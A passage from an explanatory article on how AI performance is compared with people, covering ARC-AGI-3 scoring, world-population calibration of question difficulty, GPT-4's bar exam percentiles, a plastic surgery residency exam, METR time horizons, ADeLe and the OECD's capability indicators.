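If the baseline person needs h actions to finish a level and the AI needs a actions, the AI's score for the level is (h/a)², up to a cap. An AI that uses twice as many actions gets 25 percent, and one that uses ten times as many gets 1 percent. The foundation then combines the level scores, giving later levels more weight, and averages across games.

When the foundation released the test, the best model it listed, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent. The foundation contrasted AI scores below 1 percent with a human score of 100 percent, but the two figures measure different things. The human figure is the share of games that at least two people finished, while the AI figure also depends on how few actions the AI used. A typical member of the panel would score less than 100 percent under the AI's scoring rules, because many people failed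 to finish some games and roughly half of those who finished a level used more actions than the baseline. The gap was still large, since an AI that finished every game with five times as many actions as the baseline would have scored 4 percent.

The gap closed quickly. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reported a score of 30.16 percent for that model. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported that Astra scored 62.7 percent with its standard software and 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context (the information available to it as it plays). The first score is the fairer comparison with other models.

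Neither score is a percentile. An AI could get 62.7 percent by finishing every level with about 26 percent more actions than the baseline, or by matching the baseline in about 63 percent of games and getting nowhere in the rest. The second kind of AI would be much easier for people to beat in some games. Astra's 99.9 percent means that it was about as efficient as a typical person among those who succeeded, not that it beat 99.9 percent of people. It may have been much more efficient than that, but the overall score wouldn't show it because it can't go above 100 percent.

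The foundation could calculate percentiles by ranking the AI's result on each game among all ten people, including those who failed. That would compare the AI with the public, or at least with the people who came to be tested in San Francisco. Participants had varied occupations, and the foundation didn't select them for any special ability, but they weren't necessarily representative of the public.

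### Calibrating to the whole world

Romero and colleagues use the broadest population of all. On their logarithmic scale, the level of a question is

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's population that would answer correctly and B is the base, which sets how much rarer success becomes with each level. At level 2, one person in 100 succeeds if B is 10, but one in 25 succeeds if B is 5.

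One example is a mathematics question that asks for a man's speed, given the distance between his footprints. In an international test of 15-year-olds, 19 percent got it right. The question would be at level 0.72 in base 10 if the whole world did equally well, and at level 1.10 if only 8 percent of the world could answer it. Nobody has given the question to a random sample of humanity, so it is hard to estimate the world's figure from the students' 19 percent.

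The human results come from five places:

| Source | People tested | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA 2009, a school assessment | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 |
| TIMSS 2003 and 2011, a mathematics and science assessment | pupils aged roughly 9 to 14 in dozens of countries | 300 |
| ICAR, a free set of reasoning tests | mainly two large international samples with average ages of about 25 | 25 |
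| UK Biobank, a health study | 168,415 people in Britain, recruited at ages 40 to 69 | 13 |
| ReliabilityBench, a test of language models | 189 residents of the US and UK | 401 |

None of these groups closely resembles the world's population, so Romero and colleagues use language models to adjust the results. They give a model a description of the people tested, the question and its answer, and the percentage who got it right. They then ask it to estimate what percentage of the world's population would get it right under similar conditions, considering factors such as age, access to education, forgetting and cognitive decline. They repeat this with 27 wordings of each prompt and five models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek v3.1.

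Pollsters routinely make a similar adjustment when a sample has too many graduates or too few young people. But they normally have some data on each group to reweight, whereas here the model has to extrapolate to people who never took the test.

### How good are the guesses?

Romero and colleagues checked the method on groups whose results they already knew. They gave a model the result on a question for one subgroup, such as younger people or pupils from one country, and had it predict the result for everyone in the dataset. They also report how closely the subgroups' unadjusted results matched the full results, so readers can see whether the models helped.

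| | Subgroup's raw results | Language models' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| ICAR, average error | 0.068 | 0.030 to 0.043 |
| ICAR, correlation | 0.95 | 0.92 to 0.98 |
| TIMSS, average error | 0.129 | 0.121 to 0.164 |
| TIMSS, correlation | 0.83 | 0.53 to 0.71 |

An error of 0.03 means a prediction was off by three percentage points. The correlations measure how well the predictions tracked which questions were easier or harder, where 1 is perfect.

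On ICAR, the models' adjustments cut the average error by more than a third. On TIMSS, they mostly didn't help. Two of the five models had a slightly smaller average error than the raw results, the other three had a larger one, and all five did worse on correlation. Someone with results from a single country would have got a better idea of which TIMSS questions were hard from the raw results than from any of the models' adjusted ones.

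That comparison is somewhat rough, because the raw figures are averages over countries while the models' figures come from a sample of prompts. Still, the gap in correlation is large enough that the paper's general conclusion that the method gives low errors and preserves the order of difficulty is overstated. Errors on PISA fell in between, at about 0.09 to 0.11.

The TIMSS failures varied by country. The correlation was about 0.59 for one cluster, which included the US, England and Australia. It was about 0.02 for another, which included Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, so the models could predict almost nothing about which questions were hard there. Romero and colleagues take this as evidence that the method fails predictably as cultural distance grows. That may be true, and it could help repair the method, but it is a problem for a world scale, since most people don't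 live in English-speaking countries.

Even the good ICAR result is for a fairly easy version of the problem. The model predicts the full group from a subgroup of it, so the two overlap. More importantly, the full group includes only people who took that test. Extrapolating from younger ICAR users to all ICAR users is a much smaller step than extrapolating from ICAR users to humanity, and no dataset lets anyone check the larger step.

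Indirect evidence suggests that models make the larger jump, to the world population, less accurately. The appendices report how far each model's estimates for the world lay from the test takers' actual results. On ICAR, the average distance was about 17 percentage points for DeepSeek v3.1 and 34 for Grok 3. Some distance is expected, because the world should do worse than a group made up largely of students. But these averages cover the same questions, so the two models' estimates must differ from each other by at least 17 points on average, and they can't both be right. The same reasoning gives a gap of at least 23 points on UK Biobank's questions.

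The logarithmic scale makes small errors matter more for hard questions. Underestimating a true figure of 50 percent by three points raises the level only from 0.30 to 0.33 in base 10, but the same error on a true figure of 5 percent raises it from 1.30 to 1.70. At level 3, where one person in a thousand succeeds, a three-point error would be thirty times the number being estimated. These estimates are therefore least useful at the top of the scale, where people will most want to place advanced AI.

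### One scale for many abilities

Romero and colleagues use the estimates to correct an existing scheme that rates how much a question demands of each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. The scheme assumed that each step up made success about ten times rarer, so that B was 10 throughout. They found instead that the base varied widely:

| Ability or demand | Fitted base |
|---|---|
| Volume (how long a task takes a competent person) | 32 |
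| Attention | 17 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 |

On these figures, success becomes about 32 times rarer with each level in volume but barely rarer with each level in comprehension. If that is right, an AI at level 4 in both would have done something far more unusual in volume than in comprehension, and a chart that shows the two levels at the same height would be misleading.

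The bases are less reliable than they look in the table. A language model assigned the demand levels, and language models also estimated the world's success rates, so the fit partly measures agreement between models. For understanding other people's minds, the fitted line slopes the wrong way, making higher-level questions appear easier. Romero and colleagues attribute this to having too few examples.

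Converting a level into a share of humanity also requires knowing where the scale starts, as well as its base. In spatial reasoning, the fitted line starts so high that it implies only about 1 to 3 percent of the world would succeed at level 1, although the base of 1.3 might lead one to expect that most people would.

Romero and colleagues recognise that the world population is an odd standard for "human level". It includes babies and people with cognitive decline, so AI may reach it more easily than a standard based on healthy, educated adults. But they use the population only to fix the units of their scale, much as the people who defined the metre used the size of the Earth. A tester can then place any group on the scale, such as 15-year-olds or lawyers, and compare an AI with them. They conclude that the choice of population is "not that relevant".

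The choice of reference population doesn't affect which of two systems ranks higher on a single ability, but it can change how different abilities compare. Suppose one person in ten worldwide can answer a certain algebra question, and one in ten can pass a certain memory test. Both are at level 1 in base 10. If half of educated adults can answer the algebra question but only one in ten can pass the memory test, then using educated adults as the reference population lowers algebra to level 0.3 and leaves memory at level 1. Changing the population can therefore make one of two equally hard abilities look harder, whereas changing from metres to feet keeps equal lengths equal. This matters because Romero and colleagues want a common scale mainly to compare abilities.

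## Comparing AI with people who took the same exam

Romero and colleagues had to estimate how well most of the world would answer their questions. With an existing exam, a developer can instead rank an AI system against the test-taker pool, the people who happened to take the exam and whose scores are available.

### Why use exam takers?

Comparing AI with people who have already taken an exam costs far less than recruiting people to take it. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (Bommarito and Katz, 2022) tested GPT-3.5 on official practice questions that anyone could buy for about $300. The ARC Prize Foundation paid its puzzle solvers at least $115 for 90 minutes. At that rate, paying 1,000 people to take the 12-hour Uniform Bar Exam would cost more than $900,000.

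People hired for a day to take the bar exam wouldn't have prepared for it. Most US jurisdictions require at least seven years of higher education before the exam, and most candidates then study for weeks or months. Candidates' careers depend on the result, so they have much more reason to try hard than someone hired for the day. Trained graders also mark the candidates' essays.

Limiting the comparison to test-takers also filters out some unskilled people, as the skilled-adult rule in *Levels of AGI* does, without anyone having to decide how much law a person must know to count as skilled. The filter is loose, though, since about one candidate in five fails at the first attempt.

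The bar exam also has lower stakes than it seems to for candidates who are likely to pass comfortably. Martínez points out that they gain little professionally from scoring above the pass mark, whereas a higher score on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) can get an applicant into a better law school. A system's high percentile on the bar exam is therefore partly a ranking against people who had little professional reason to aim higher.

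The system and the people also work under different conditions. Candidates sit the bar exam without books, but Martínez argues that GPT-4 in effect takes it with the books open because it learned from so much text. That is a little harsh, since candidates also rely on what they remember from reading, but no candidate has read nearly as much.

### How OpenAI used exam scores in 2023

OpenAI's report on GPT-4 is out of date as a guide to what AI can do, but it shows how the method works in practice. It gave percentiles for 26 tests, counting sections such as GRE verbal separately. For some other tests, such as three sommelier theory exams, it gave only the share of correct answers.

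For most multiple-choice sections, OpenAI tried out its methods on one exam paper and then ran GPT-4 once on another for the final score. A slightly earlier version of GPT-4 answered the essay questions, also once each. A combined score on an exam with both kinds of question therefore comes from two versions of the model.

OpenAI also searched GPT-4's training data for the exam questions, recalculated each score without any it found, and reported the lower score. On the LSAT, 39 percent of the questions were in the training data. GPT-4 scored 163 on the full paper, at about the 88th percentile, and 169 without those questions, at about the 97th. The increase suggests that the remaining questions were easier for it. The 97th percentile would have been a less direct comparison, because the people in the LSAT's score table had answered the whole paper.

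The human pools differed greatly. GPT-4 reached at least the 99th percentile among students who had qualified for the semifinal of a US biology olympiad. On Codeforces, a programming contest site, it was below the 5th percentile, even though OpenAI allowed it ten attempts at each problem.

### Where the 90th percentile came from

Finding a percentile for the bar exam was harder because there was no official table. The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, doesn't publish percentiles for the total score, and states usually publish only pass rates. OpenAI cites official score distributions for its other exams, but Martínez checked the sources and found that none covers the bar exam.

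A group including researchers from the legal AI company Casetext ran the test for OpenAI, and *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) reported the results. Martínez found a footnote in an early draft of the paper saying that a percentile chart from a recent sitting would put GPT-4 close to the 90th percentile and ChatGPT below the 10th. The footnote didn't identify the chart.

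The best-known charts come from Illinois, which published percentiles for its own bar exam until it switched to the similar Uniform Bar Exam in July 2019. In its February 2019 chart, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile, which fits the claim that GPT-4's score of 298 was around the top 10%.

The February chart fits OpenAI's claim about the older model, GPT-3.5, less well. GPT-3.5 scored 213, which is at about the 2nd percentile on that chart, but OpenAI listed it at about the 10th. OpenAI may have copied both figures from the footnote and changed "below the 10th" to "about the 10th".

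### One score in four groups

Martínez compared the February chart with a July chart from Illinois and with his own estimates for two other groups:

| Score out of 400 | February takers | July takers | First-time takers | First-time takers who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 98th | 90th | 82nd | 74th |
| 310 | 94th | 82nd | 74th | 62nd |
| 300 | 90th | 70th | 64th | 48th |
| 290 | 85th | 59th | 53rd | 31st |
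| 280 | 73rd | 48th | 41st | 15th |
| 270 (usual pass mark) | 58th | 37th | 31st | 0 |

A score of 300 beats nine in ten of the people who took the exam in February, but fewer than half of the first-time takers who passed.

February candidates do worse than July candidates because so many of them have already failed the exam. Most American law students graduate in the spring and take the exam in July, so people who fail then can try again in February. In February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates in Illinois were repeating the exam. In February 2023, 62 percent of first-time takers there passed, compared with 35 percent of repeat takers. The overall pass rate was 43 percent, which implies that about 70 percent of the candidates were repeat takers. The July pass rate was 68 percent.

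The difference is visible across the scale. On the Illinois charts, the middle candidate scored about 264 in February and about 282 in July.

Repeat takers also lower July's scores. They make up about 23 percent of July candidates nationally and score on average 16 points lower than first-time takers on the multiple-choice half. Martínez prefers to count only first attempts, because otherwise a person who fails three times adds three low scores to the comparison.

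That seems right for comparing GPT-4 with newly trained lawyers. A comparison with everyone who sits the exam should include repeat takers, and the July chart gives a reasonable rough estimate for that, at about the 68th percentile. It's much harder to think of a question that calls for comparing GPT-4 with February's candidates alone.

### Estimating how first-time takers scored

No published chart covers first-time takers, so Martínez estimated their scores. Their average on the multiple-choice half was 143.8 out of 200, according to official figures. The examiners scale the essay half to match the multiple-choice half, so he used the same average for both, for a total of 287.6.

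He then assumed that the total scores follow a bell curve, which is completely described by its average and standard deviation. If μ is the average, x is the pass mark, and z is the number of standard deviations between them (negative if the pass mark is below the average), then the standard deviation is

σ = (x − μ) / z

The share of people who fail determines z. On a bell curve, for example, 31 percent of people score more than about half a standard deviation below the average. Martínez took the pass mark and the first-time pass rate from New York, which has the most candidates.

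The published percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 35.5 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is 10.4 points, or 0.29 standard deviations, above the average. About 62 percent of a bell curve lies below that point, which gives the 62nd percentile figure.

Several of these assumptions could be wrong. Real scores may not follow a bell curve exactly, and New York's candidates may differ from the national candidates whose scores were used for the average. The standard deviation also looks slightly too large, because it is about twice the figure for each half of the exam. Doubling would be correct only if scores on the two halves were perfectly correlated.

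None of this changes the result for first-time takers much, because GPT-4's score is close to their average. A standard deviation of 30 would put it at the 64th percentile, and one of 40 at the 60th. Getting it back to the 90th would require a standard deviation of about 8 points, which is far too small for an exam on which nearly a third of first-time takers score below the usual pass mark, 18 points under the average.

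### Counting only the people who passed

Ranking GPT-4 against lawyers means leaving out the candidates who failed. If F is the percentile of a score among all first-time takers and f is the percentile of the pass mark, the score's percentile among those who passed is

100 × (F − f) / (100 − f)

A score of 300 is higher than the scores of 64 of every 100 first-time takers. Of those 64, 31 failed the exam and 33 passed. Since 69 of every 100 first-time takers passed, a score of 300 is higher than 48 percent of passing scores.

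This is the same calculation that converts a percentile among all adults into one among skilled adults, with people counted as skilled if they passed the exam. It works for any score at or above the pass mark.

Martínez gives two percentiles for GPT-4 in this group, the 48th in the abstract and the 45th in the detailed results. The formula gives (62 − 31) / 69, or 45 percent, for a score of 298 and 48 percent for a score of 300, so the abstract's figure seems to be based on a score of 300. OpenAI reported a score of 298, so the 45th is the better estimate.

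GPT-4's percentile among those who passed is also less certain than the 62nd, because the standard deviation affects both how many people failed and how many people GPT-4 outscored. GPT-4 would be at the 49th percentile of those who passed if the standard deviation were 30 and at the 41st if it were 40, slightly below the median in both cases.

Some lawyers failed the exam once or twice before passing, so limiting the comparison to people who passed at the first attempt probably makes it harder for GPT-4. More seriously, Martínez notes that the exam covers general law, not the law of any particular state, and that answering multiple-choice questions isn't much like legal work. A system that scores near the median of successful candidates therefore isn't necessarily about as good as a typical lawyer.

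### The essays

The total score hides a large difference between the two halves of the exam. GPT-4 scored 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half, which consists of six essays and two longer practical tasks. Martínez ranked the halves separately:

| | February takers | July takers | First-time takers | First-time takers who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 95th | 86th | 79th | 69th |
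| Written half | 69th | 48th | 42nd | 15th |
| Whole exam | about 90th | 68th | 62nd | 45th |

GPT-4's writing score was below the median for July's candidates, and 85 percent of first-time takers who passed did at least as well. Martínez thinks the written half of the exam is the better guide to legal ability because it is closer to lawyers' daily work.

The 15th percentile is probably a bit low. He calculated it by assuming that everyone who scored below 135 on the written half failed the whole exam. But some people with weak essays pass because they do well on multiple choice, and GPT-4 would outscore them on the essays. He accepts that the assumption is unrealistic but expects the errors in the two halves to balance out.

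There is a bigger problem with the 140 itself. The written score came from graders whose methods differed from the official ones in several ways:

| | Official grading | Grading of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | detailed guidelines for each question | sample "good" answers from Maryland |
| Graders | people trained to mark this exam | some of the paper's own authors, who were trained lawyers |
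| Consistency | graders first mark 30 practice essays without knowing who wrote them, and compare scores | independent lawyers marked some of the answers blind |

Maryland describes its sample answers as neither average nor necessarily perfect, and doesn't say what marks they got. This makes it hard to know what mark an equally good answer deserves. The independent lawyers' scores matched or exceeded the authors' own, which somewhat eases concerns about bias, but the lawyers, like the authors, had no official guidelines.

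Katz and colleagues report that GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on the written questions. According to Martínez, they acknowledged that marking essays is a matter of judgement but thought their marks were unlikely to be wrong enough to change whether GPT-4 passed. They are almost certainly right. GPT-4's total was 28 points above the usual pass mark, so it would fail only if its written score dropped from 140 to below 112.

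A scoring error too small to affect whether GPT-4 passed could still change its percentile. If its true written score were 131 instead of 140, GPT-4 would fall from the 42nd percentile to the 24th among first-time takers on the written half, and from the 62nd to about the 52nd on the whole exam. A lower written score would also be consistent with GPT-4's weak results on the other exams that required essays.

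### How much the prompt matters

The multiple-choice score held up better. Martínez repeated that part of the test 50 times, using five randomness settings and two prompts, and GPT-4 got 75.6 percent of the questions right, compared with an average of 75.7 percent in the original tests. Neither the randomness setting nor the choice of prompt made a significant difference.

Those two prompts were fairly similar, however, so he tried a wider range. One simply asked GPT-4 to answer the question. The other told it what kind of exam it was taking, specified the format of the answer and included worked examples. Each version ran five times:

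| | Bare prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 70.9% | 79.5% |
| Approximate score out of 200 | 150 | 164 |
| Percentile among July takers | 70th | 95th |
| Percentile among first-time takers | 64th | 87th |
| Percentile among first-time takers who passed | 48th | 82nd |

Changing only the prompt moved GPT-4 by 23 percentile points among first-time takers. Switching the reference population from February's candidates to successful first-time takers moved the percentile of its original multiple-choice score by a similar amount, 26 points. Reporting a percentile with its reference population but not its prompt therefore leaves out important information.

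The detailed prompt seems fairer. Bommarito and Katz explain that preparation courses teach candidates how to read and answer the exam's questions, as well as the law. A candidate who had never seen a practice question would also do worse, and a few worked examples give a model a small part of the help that candidates get from these courses.

Trying many prompts and reporting the best result is less fair. Bommarito and Katz ran GPT-3.5 through 107 sample exams with different prompts and settings, and their headline figure of 50.3 percent came from the best combination. They were open about this, and it was a sensible way to find out what the model could do, but the score table for people shows what each candidate got in a single sitting.

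### The reply to Martínez

Martínez posted a draft of his analysis in May 2023. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reported that Katz and Bommarito stood by their conclusions, including the 90th-percentile figure, and planned to correct "points of confusion and misunderstanding" in the final version of their paper. OpenAI declined to comment when the journal version of Martínez's critique appeared in 2024, according to Tech Brew.

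In the abstract of the final paper, Katz and colleagues write that GPT-4 scored about 297 and beat human test takers in five of the seven multiple-choice subjects, but they give no percentile.

Katz and Bommarito can defend the 90th percentile as a reading of one chart, since 298 is close to the 90th percentile of Illinois's February candidates. But OpenAI described GPT-4 as being in the top 10 percent "of test takers", without mentioning February, and that chart can't support the broader claim. On the July chart, a score would have to be about 320 to be in the top 10 percent.

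Martínez's correction also leaves most of GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 intact. He puts GPT-3.5 at the 2nd percentile of first-time takers, so GPT-4 gained 60 percentile points, compared with the 80 that OpenAI reported.

### Trainee surgeons, year by year

An exam for trainee plastic surgeons avoids some of these difficulties. American residents (doctors in specialist training) take it every year, and the organisers publish a table that converts scores into percentiles for each year of training. Freedman and Nappier (2023), in *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5*, gave the models the questions from the 2021 and 2022 exams, so the residents in each table had answered the same questions as the models. All the questions were multiple choice, so there were no essays to grade.

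They estimated that GPT-4 got 75 percent right on the 2022 paper, compared with 54 percent for GPT-3.5. Among all 1,302 residents, GPT-4 was at the 88th percentile and GPT-3.5 at the 8th. The table gives a more detailed picture for residents in the six-year programme:

| Year of training | GPT-3.5 (54% correct) | GPT-4 (estimated 75% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 37th | 100th |
| Second | 7th | 97th |
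| Third | 2nd | 93rd |
| Fourth | 3rd | 85th |
| Fifth | 0 | 68th |
| Sixth | 0 | 68th |

The 88th percentile is an average of GPT-4's standing in each year group, weighted by the number of residents. It would rise if programmes took on more beginners, even if GPT-4 and every existing resident performed as before. The 68th percentile is a better guide to whether GPT-4 has the knowledge of a nearly qualified surgeon.

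Even a reference group of "nearly qualified" doctors can be defined in more than one way. Doctors who have already trained in another surgical specialty can take a three-year programme. GPT-4 was at the 95th percentile of final-year residents in that programme, but at the 76th percentile of final-year residents on both routes combined.

Whether a score passes can also depend on the resident's year of training. Freedman and Nappier say that most programmes treat the 30th percentile as a pass, so GPT-3.5's score would pass for a first-year resident but not for a resident in any later year. This pass mark is norm-referenced, unlike the bar exam's.

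The GPT-4 score is much less reliable than the table. Freedman and Nappier had limited access to the model, so they gave it only the questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong and assumed it would get all the others right. When they checked 25 of the others, GPT-4 got 22 right. They took this as support for their estimate, but it suggests a substantially lower score. If GPT-4 got 88 percent of all the others right, its total would fall from 75 percent to about 68.5 percent, which is between the 52nd and 56th percentiles of all residents and between the 15th and 18th of sixth-years.

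A check of 25 questions is too small to be conclusive. Two more correct answers would have raised the corrected score to about the 78th percentile of all residents, and two fewer would have lowered it to about the 33rd. GPT-4 also saw only text, which put it at a disadvantage on the roughly one in six questions that included an image or a table. So the 88th percentile may be too high or, less likely, too low, even though 1,302 people sat the exam and their scores are known exactly.

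## Measuring AI without percentiles

GPT-4's estimated score on the plastic surgery exam put it at the 100th percentile of first-year residents and the 68th of sixth-years, although its answers were the same. Some researchers have built scales that don't rank AI systems against people, so a result depends only on what the system did.

### The case against percentiles

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system that misses 4 fractures in every 100, which puts it at the 60th percentile of radiologists. If radiologists' training improves, the system might fall to the 40th percentile without missing any more fractures. As on exams, the percentile also doesn't show how large the gaps are between the system's miss rate and those of the radiologists. Comparing it with another system's percentile among translators would mean little.

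Percentiles are least useful when AI is very good. Once a system outperforms everyone, it stays at the 100th percentile however much it improves. A new version of the chess program Stockfish could beat the current version in every game and still get the same percentile. This ceiling will matter more as AI overtakes the best people at more tasks.

Percentiles also require human scores on the same test. When a test becomes too easy for AI systems, researchers replace it with a harder one, and Romero and colleagues point out that the old human baseline is then of little use.

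### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR, a non-profit research organisation, measures AI against the time people need to do a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced its "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. A system that succeeds is usually several times faster than the person.

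Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking a certain kind of file from a list of four, takes about three seconds. Speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes about eight hours.

They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts. (For two attempts, that is the square root of one time multiplied by the other, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours.) They then ran each AI system about eight times on each task and fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Their formula can be written as

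p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the system's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls. The fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that best match the system's successes and failures. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and p is one half, whatever β is.

Kwa and colleagues found that the length of task that systems complete 80 percent of the time is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If it is five times shorter, β is about 0.86, and a system with a one-hour horizon has these chances:

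| Time the task takes a person | Chance that the system succeeds |
|---|---|
| 2.4 minutes | 94% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 5 hours | 20% |
| 25 hours | 6% |

Time horizons are averages over many tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is therefore a poor guide to whether a system can do a particular task.

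### The latest readings

The last system METR added to its chart by May 2026 was an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Finding the 50 percent point accurately requires many tasks of about that length, and METR's longest take people about 30 hours.

The results also depend more on statistical choices as systems approach this limit. METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake cut recent systems' horizons by up to 20 percent but had less effect on earlier ones.

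METR published a further update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and some that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. METR also asked AI systems to design new tests of AI. Its staff assessed these tests against a standard of usefulness, without using a percentile or time horizon, and didn't consider any of them useful.

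### Whose hours?

A time horizon still depends on people, because somebody has to be timed. METR mostly times skilled contractors who are new to the project, and compares them to new hires or freelancers. Kwa and colleagues also had contractors fix four problems in METR's own code that the people who maintain it had already fixed:

| Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
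| 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | 76 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 6 | 93 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 | 64 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 19 | 88 minutes |

The AI systems succeeded about as often as the contractors' times predicted, but less often than the maintainers' times predicted. The last problem in the table only required adding simple comments to ten files, yet no system completed it in about 30 attempts. A system with a one-hour horizon may therefore fail at jobs that take a company's own programmers five minutes.

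If one group took twice as long as another on every task, using the slower group would double every horizon. The systems would stay in the same order, and their horizons would grow at the same rate. That would be an advantage over percentiles, because changing the reference population can stretch one part of a percentile scale and compress another.

But real groups don't differ by a constant ratio. In the table, the ratio ranges from 6 to 19, while the extra time is always between 64 and 93 minutes. Contractors seem to spend that time getting to know unfamiliar code rather than working more slowly throughout. If so, a task that takes a contractor 16 hours might take a maintainer nearly 15, whereas the ratios would suggest one to three hours. Four problems are too few to settle this, and the contractor's solution to the 20-minute problem still needed changes.

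A fixed amount of extra time has a much larger effect on short tasks than on long ones, so the choice of people can also affect how fast AI seems to be improving. Kwa and colleagues found a possible example when they calculated horizons from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Its task lengths are estimates for an engineer who has already spent a few hours with the code:

| | METR's tasks | SWE-bench Verified |
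|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus's horizon | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| o1's horizon | 39 minutes | 51 minutes |
| Time for horizons to double, 2024 systems | 143 days | about 70 days |

OpenAI's o1 had about 6 times the horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus on METR's tasks, but about 62 times on SWE-bench. The two sets contain different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. But Kwa and colleagues found that four of the easiest SWE-bench problems took contractors about 33 minutes on average, compared with an estimate of about 4 minutes. Estimates that are too low for easy problems make weaker systems look worse and progress look faster.

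METR's times also leave out people who failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent. An error as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of this analysis, so the trend seems much more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had timed stronger people on harder tasks, which could affect the trend too.

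For seven research tasks, Kwa and colleagues also used human scores to define success. They assigned each task a fixed length of eight hours and counted a system as successful if it reached the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. Success on these tasks is norm-referenced, since higher human scores would have made it harder to achieve.

### What time horizons do better

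*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that human working time gives different tasks a common unit. But working time can't fully explain which tasks are difficult for AI. AI systems fail at some simple problems about space or physics that people solve very quickly, and can quickly do some tasks that would take people an extremely long time.

Equal steps on the time-horizon scale aren't equally difficult either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Percentiles have a similar problem, but with time horizons a better statistical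 model can partly correct for it.

Time horizons can distinguish between systems that would all be near the top of a percentile scale. But they still have a ceiling, because a task that nobody can do has no human completion time. Kwa and colleagues note that a system that succeeds at least half the time on every task human experts can do would have an infinite 50% horizon. A far better system would have the same horizon.

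### Rating the questions instead

ADeLe, the scheme that Romero and colleagues calibrated to the world's population, starts by rating what a question requires. It has written guidelines for 18 kinds of demand, with levels from 0 to 5 and above. A language model reads the question and its scoring rules, without seeing any AI system's answers, and gives it a level for each demand. For example, a question might need a lot of mathematical reasoning but little attention to detail.

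Testers can then give a system many rated questions and see how its success changes as each demand rises. A system might correctly answer most questions at level 2 for reasoning but few at level 4. Changing the reference population from lawyers to schoolchildren would not change these results.

ADeLe's language model can rate a question that nobody has answered, so ADeLe could in principle include questions too hard for anyone. It therefore avoids the ceiling that limits percentiles and time horizons, provided the model can judge such questions properly.

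ADeLe still partly depends on people, though. One of its 18 demands, "volume", is based on how long a task takes a competent person. The original rule of thumb, that success becomes about ten times rarer with each level, also refers to people. A tester can ignore the rule and still use the guidelines, but the levels for different abilities then have no common unit.

### Describing levels in words

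The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that does research on education and the economy, describes AI's abilities in words. Its AI Capability Indicators, which it has published in a trial version, cover nine areas, including language, creativity and vision. Here is a shortened version of the five-level language scale:

| Level | What the system can do | Typical task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | match keywords in one language | keyword search |
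| 2 | produce grammatical language and solve basic problems | analysing sentence structure |
| 3 | reliably understand and express correct meanings, with some logic and social reasoning | scoring essays |
| 4 | interpret context, handle a very wide range of languages and keep learning | dialogue |
| 5 | capture tone and humour, think critically and learn any language from a little data | describing videos |

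The OECD puts the most advanced language models roughly at level 3 because they know a lot but struggle with reasoning and don't keep learning after training. It puts Apple's Siri at a low level 2. It uses ChatGPT 4o as its example of a current chatbot on the social interaction scale, so the level 3 rating is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

Each level combines several abilities, so some systems are hard to place. A model that handles context extremely well in hundreds of languages but learns nothing after training meets only part of the description of level 4. On its problem-solving scale, for example, the OECD puts language models at level 3 for understanding everyday descriptions of problems but closer to level 1 for the kinds of problem they can solve.

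Some of the descriptions also refer to human performance. The OECD compares level 1 problems on that scale to questions on typical standardised tests for people, and level 3 mathematical and scientific problems to the word problems on such tests. Other descriptions include abilities beyond those of an ordinary person, such as learning any language from a small amount of data.

### Does it matter that people set the standard?

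All three alternatives still involve some comparison with people, but their supporters can reply that the methods need people only to set up the scale. Once METR has timed people on a task, it can test later systems on that task without timing anyone again. The bar exam's pass mark can likewise be reused once it has been set.

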